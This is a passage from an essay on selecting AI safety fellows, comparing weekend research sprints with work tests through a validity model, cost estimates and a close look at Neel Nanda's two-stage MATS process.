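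Neither format does much to stop candidates using AI at home. MATS generally bans language models, but Neel Nanda strongly recommends them to his own applicants because he wants to see how well people do research with the tools they would use in practice. A ban gives an advantage to applicants who break it, while allowing models favours those who can afford better ones. A programme that wants to see someone reason without AI has to watch them do it, which is practical in half-hour calls with 30 finalists but not throughout a weekend sprint.

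People who aren't selected generally get more from a sprint than from a work test. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* compares rejection letters from 20 organisations in and around the field, a few of which offered almost no feedback or advice. MATS gave much better feedback to one applicant who reached its third stage, sending long comments on their work test, many of them generated by a language model. Publishing some work is among the most common advice in the letters. Sprint entrants have already written something they could publish, while a work test answer usually has to stay private because the programme wants to reuse the task.

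### Who has a free weekend

Parents of small children, people who work on Saturdays and people who keep a sabbath may be unable to enter a weekend sprint, or may get half as much done as their teammates. The judges won't know why a report is thin. A four-hour work test that people can take on any day excludes far fewer of them.

Organisers can reply that work tests exclude people too, but less visibly. Programmes usually offer a test only to applicants who have passed a first screen of CVs and written answers. MATS says it gave more weight to references from people at AI safety organisations than to any other references, and a newcomer is unlikely to have one. A sprint requires no CV or referee, and people can enter from home or a local site without moving to Berkeley or London. Entry isn't always open (Bogotá turned away about two thirds of its applicants), but the guide to rejection letters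 lists Apart's hackathons among the things people can do "now", without being selected first. A sprint is one of the easiest ways for an unknown person to get an expert to read their work.

The advantage of a sprint comes from open entry, which doesn't require everyone to work on the same weekend. An organiser could let people use any 48 hours within a three-week window, or set an open 12-hour task and ask for no CV. This would lose some of the teamwork and live mentoring, which matter much more if the sprint is meant to teach people than if it is meant to select them.

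Programmes also have little reason of their own to fix the problem. Suppose a third of 1,000 equally able people can't take part. They lose any chance of a place, but on the assumptions of the example below, the share of successes among the 20 people chosen falls only from 21% to 20%.

### Filling 20 places

Suppose a programme has 20 places, one candidate in ten would do well if given one, and scores and later performance follow bell curves. The work test has a validity of 0.33, the average for work samples in other jobs. The sprint has a validity of 0.2 for an individual entrant, a guess that allows for shared credit and disagreement between judges.

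Measured in standard deviations above the average candidate, a person has to perform at 1.28 or better to be in the top tenth and so count as a success. Someone with a score of *x* on a signal of validity *r* has an expected performance of *rx*, and performance among people with that same score has a spread of √(1 − *r*²). The chance of success is therefore the share of a bell curve above

(1.28 − *rx*) / √(1 − *r*²)

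If the sprint alone is used to choose 20 of 1,000 people, the chosen 2% have an average score of 2.42, so their expected performance is 0.2 × 2.42 = 0.48. The formula gives (1.28 − 0.48)/0.98, or about 0.81, and 21% of a bell curve lies above that.

If 20 of 100 people are chosen by work test alone, their average score is 1.40, so their expected performance is 0.33 × 1.40 = 0.46. The formula gives (1.28 − 0.46)/0.94 = 0.87, and 19% of the curve lies above that. Calculating the chance for each score separately, instead of using the average score, raises the result to just under 20%.

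**Sprint, then work test.** The best 100 of 1,000 sprint entrants have an average score of 1.75 and an expected performance of 0.35, and 17% of them would succeed. Giving those 100 the work test and taking the best 20 raises expected performance by about 0.45, to 0.80. The spread is now about 0.93, so the formula gives (1.28 − 0.80)/0.93 = 0.52, and 30% of the 20 would succeed.

With 20 places to fill, either method alone would produce about four successes and using both would produce about six, compared with two from choosing at random. The calculation for both methods assumes that sprint and work test scores are related only through the performance they both predict. If both methods also rewarded something else, such as polished writing, and their scores correlated at 0.3, the success rate would fall only to 29%.

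If the programme gave the work test to all 1,000 people and took the best 20, 31% of them would succeed, slightly more than if it used a sprint first. A four-hour test would take the candidates 4,000 hours in total, while a sprint for 1,000 people followed by 100 work tests would take them more than 20,000 hours and save the staff almost nothing. An ordinary application form could also replace the sprint as the first filter. If careful reading of the forms also had a validity of 0.2, it would select 100 people who were just as good on average, for a couple of hours of each applicant's time. MATS's results from two of its three cohorts suggest that a good reading of an application could be at least that informative.

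A sprint is an inefficient way to screen people who would have applied anyway. It is worth running if it brings in people who wouldn't have applied or whose applications would have understated their ability, or if the entrants benefit from the weekend itself.

The result also depends on two assumed numbers in the example, the sprint's validity and the base rate among its entrants. The table shows how the share of successes changes as these vary, with the work test's validity held at 0.33.

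| Sprint's validity | Sprint only, 10% base rate | Sprint then work test, 10% base rate | Sprint only, 5% base rate | Sprint then work test, 5% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15% | 25% | 8% | 14% |
| 0.2 | 21% | 30% | 12% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 28% | 36% | 17% | 23% |

The benchmark is the 20% success rate from giving the work test to 100 ordinary applicants, of whom 10% would succeed (the base rate). A sprint alone matches it if the sprint's validity is at least 0.18 and its entrants are as able as the applicants. With a validity of 0.2, the sprint does worse than the benchmark if fewer than about 9% of its entrants would succeed. Halving the base rate lowers the success rate more than reducing the sprint's validity from 0.2 to 0.1, whether the programme uses the sprint alone or before a work test. A sprint can make up for a weaker signal by drawing a larger pool, but only if the people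 in that pool are just as good.

Sprint pools may well be weaker. Most of the people in Bogotá were new to AI safety, which is little evidence about their talent but may affect how soon they could do useful research. Some programmes also send rejected applicants to hackathons. In a letter reproduced in *AI fellowship rejection letter templates and lessons*, the Lisbon AI Safety Hub tells its rejected applicants to "put the hackathon on your calendar". Some of those people will have been near misses, but a sprint full of other programmes' rejected applicants probably has a lower base rate of strong candidates than the programmes' own applicant pools.

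Real work tests seldom go to 100 unscreened applicants. In summer 2026, MATS cut its field from 1,991 to 804 between the first screen and the mentors' review, when most of the tests took place. If an earlier screen had raised the base rate among the 100 to 17%, the work test alone would reach 30%, the same as the combination.

MATS concludes that the applicant pool limits the quality of a cohort more than the scoring rules do. It reports that mentors' average ratings of fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in four successive cohorts, even though it had partly moved to central review of applications by the last one. But mentors may rate each cohort against what they have come to expect, in which case the ratings would look stable even if the fellows were improving.

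### How Neel Nanda chooses his fellows

Nanda's stream at MATS combines a sprint with a work test more thoroughly than any other programme whose process is public. His 2025 round opened with a 12-to-20-hour task, which had to be on interpretability, and applicants could take up to two more hours to summarise their findings. Nanda suggested a long list of problems. He also accepted existing work but held it to a higher standard. He wanted applicants to state a hypothesis, collect evidence for and against it, and explain the result clearly. Ideally, the application would teach him something.

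This first task lies somewhere between a sprint and a work test. Applicants chose the problem, as in a sprint, but they worked alone and on days that suited them. Nothing in the task depended on a CV. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* quotes Nanda describing his admissions for an earlier round as relying heavily on a work task, without interviews.

About 32 people reached the five-week online phase. They spent the first three weeks part-time, reading, attending talks and working together on projects that lasted a few days. The last two weeks were a full-time research sprint in pairs, and Nanda chose whom to keep largely based on how the sprint went. The eight or so people with the best projects spent twelve weeks in Berkeley, where each pair wrote a paper and Nanda supervised each pair for an hour and a half a week.

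The sprint's two full-time weeks come to about 80 hours per person, four times what someone might work in a weekend hackathon, so a pair has time to try another experiment if one fails. The three weeks of preparation also reduced the advantage of people who already knew the tools. Working in pairs makes it harder to tell who did what, though not as hard as in a team of four. If Nanda takes both members of a pair, he is choosing about four projects out of sixteen. He has also had five weeks to see how people work, so he doesn't depend on the final report alone.

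The next round was the same size. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025) lists an application deadline of 23 December 2025, an online phase for about 32 people from 2 February to 6 March, and a twelve-week in-person phase for about eight of them from 1 June.

The people Nanda doesn't keep still get an unusual amount out of the process. In one earlier cohort, five of them found other MATS mentors through it, and he helped eight to ten write papers based on their sprint projects. The median participant thought the online phase was 1.5 to 2.5 times as valuable as what they would otherwise have been doing. Arthur Conmy, a researcher at Anthropic who mentors at MATS, will interview people from the sprint whom Nanda doesn't get to work with, according to MATS's *Arthur Conmy*. Conmy also considers fast execution highly important and finds it easier to steer a project than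 to teach someone to work fast, so a sprint that rewards speed is a useful test for mentors like him.

The process also has drawbacks. Applicants who don't reach the online phase have done at least a day and a half of unpaid work. Two full-time weeks are hard to combine with a job, and the sessions are held in the evening UK time, which is inconvenient for people in Asia. Nanda warns that some people find the competition very stressful. He also describes his own assessments as "super noisy". His fellows have a good publication record, but that may be partly due to his supervision.

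### The trainees MATS's general score rejected

Nanda gave five of the eight places in one cohort to people with very little interpretability experience, so his process reaches candidates whom a CV would undersell. MATS data seem to show how many of them its own process would have missed. Applications for the other streams opened during Nanda's summer 2026 round, and 23 of his trainees also went through the general process. MATS reports that 9 of them passed on its composite score and 14 were rejected. At least one stream later ranked 5 of the 9 who passed and 8 of the 14 who were rejected.

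Those rates are almost identical, 56% and 57%, so the general score did not help predict which trainees a mentor would want. It also passed 9 of Nanda's 23 trainees (39%), about the same as the 40% of everyone past the first screen who reached the mentors, although that 40% includes some people whom MATS let through by special routes. With only 23 trainees, the true rate could be anywhere from 22% to 59%. Still, Nanda had chosen these people based on at least 12 hours of research, and we would expect a score that measured the same ability to pass clearly more of them.

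None of this proves that the score was wrong about the 14. The streams that ranked them may include Nanda's own, and the 8 could be the 8 or so people he kept. In that case, the figures would be evidence only that Nanda likes the people he selects. If he ranked no more than about eight people, other mentors must have ranked at least five of the 13, but those could all be people who had passed. Some trainees may also have put little effort into a second application because they already had a place in Nanda's online phase.

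MATS draws the opposite conclusion, that its score correctly identified the 14 as below the bar. This is circular, because the score defines the bar, and it doesn't fit the published numbers. The 14 had an average composite score of 2.12, above the cut-off of 0.00 that MATS gives. On the empirical track, other rejected applicants averaged 1.78 and applicants who reached the mentors averaged 2.46, so the 14 seem to have been fairly ordinary candidates by this measure.

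Different aims probably explain some of the disagreement. According to MATS, interpretability streams give a lot of weight to mathematics and research skills, while streams on controlling AI systems give more weight to software engineering and soft skills. Mathematics counts for just 7% of the composite score, because it is a fifth of the technical part, which is 35% of the total. A score designed to suit all the empirical streams could easily undervalue people who suit this interpretability stream.

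MATS's *How consistent are streams with the central composite?* says that when a stream departs from the general score, either the stream has noticed something the score misses or it is ranking on noise. We can't tell from the 23 trainees which is true of Nanda, but they do show that two serious attempts to find good researchers can disagree about most of the same people. A programme should therefore be slow to let one general score overrule a mentor who has watched someone work.

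### What to score, whom to follow and what a prize should earn

A sprint that only has to narrow 1,000 people to 100 doesn't need to identify the best entry. Its judges can concentrate on questions they have a fair chance of agreeing on, such as whether the team ran the obvious control and whether its claims go further than its results. Interviewers can judge later whether the idea was important. The organiser should also record a separate score for each criterion, so that a mentor who wants careful experimenters and one who wants bold ideas can use the same results differently.

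Strict scoring of this kind will miss some unusual people, so it makes sense to keep a few invitations for entries that one judge loved and the others didn't. MATS did something similar in 2026, when it let in 118 people whom a language model had recommended for particular streams. MATS reports that streams ranked 13 of them (11%), compared with 19% of everyone at that stage and none of the 892 applicants it had left out. The comparison with the 892 isn't fair, since mentors hardly saw them, but finding 13 extra people whom a mentor wanted is a reasonable result.

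The most informative people to follow up are those who just missed an invitation and those who did the same work but weren't chosen. *Lessons from two years of talent search pilots* describes an experiment with 755 applicants at another talent programme. It compared accepted people with narrowly rejected ones three months later and adjusted for differences between them. Three months is too short to judge a researcher, but long enough to learn who is still working on the subject. Money shouldn't be an obstacle, since *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* puts total spending on such programmes at $70 million or more, and a few weeks of looking people up would cost a tiny fraction of that.

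Nanda's rounds offer an unusually good opportunity to test whether sprint performance predicts later work. In each round, about 24 people complete the same two-week sprint but aren't kept, and some of them go on to work with other MATS mentors, who rate them. Comparing those ratings with Nanda's view of their sprints would avoid having one person judge both. If only five people per cohort go on to other mentors, it would take ten cohorts to get the margin of error on the correlation below 0.3, so MATS would do better to include every stream that recruits from the sprint. A shared applicant database, which some people in the field are already building, could make it easier to trace those who went elsewhere, if applicants agree.

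A prize should usually earn an interview or a work test rather than a place, because places are expensive. MATS gives each winter 2027 fellow a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 of computing, plus housing and food. In the example, filling 20 such places straight from the sprint would cost a little over $200,000 per success, counting only the stipend and computing. Paying 100 entrants to take a work test first, at $250 each including marking, would add $1,250 to the cost of each place but reduce the cost per success to under $150,000. These amounts depend on invented numbers, but skipping the test would save money only if the test were very expensive or nearly useless.

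Awarding a place directly makes more sense when the place is itself a cheap trial. Apart's proposal stage, at about $1,000 per person, was closer to a long interview than to a fellowship. It also makes more sense after a sprint on an employer's own problem, like METR's. If someone entered alone, built something the employer can use and can explain every decision in it, the sprint has already served as the work test, and a second one would mostly take up another of that person's weekends.
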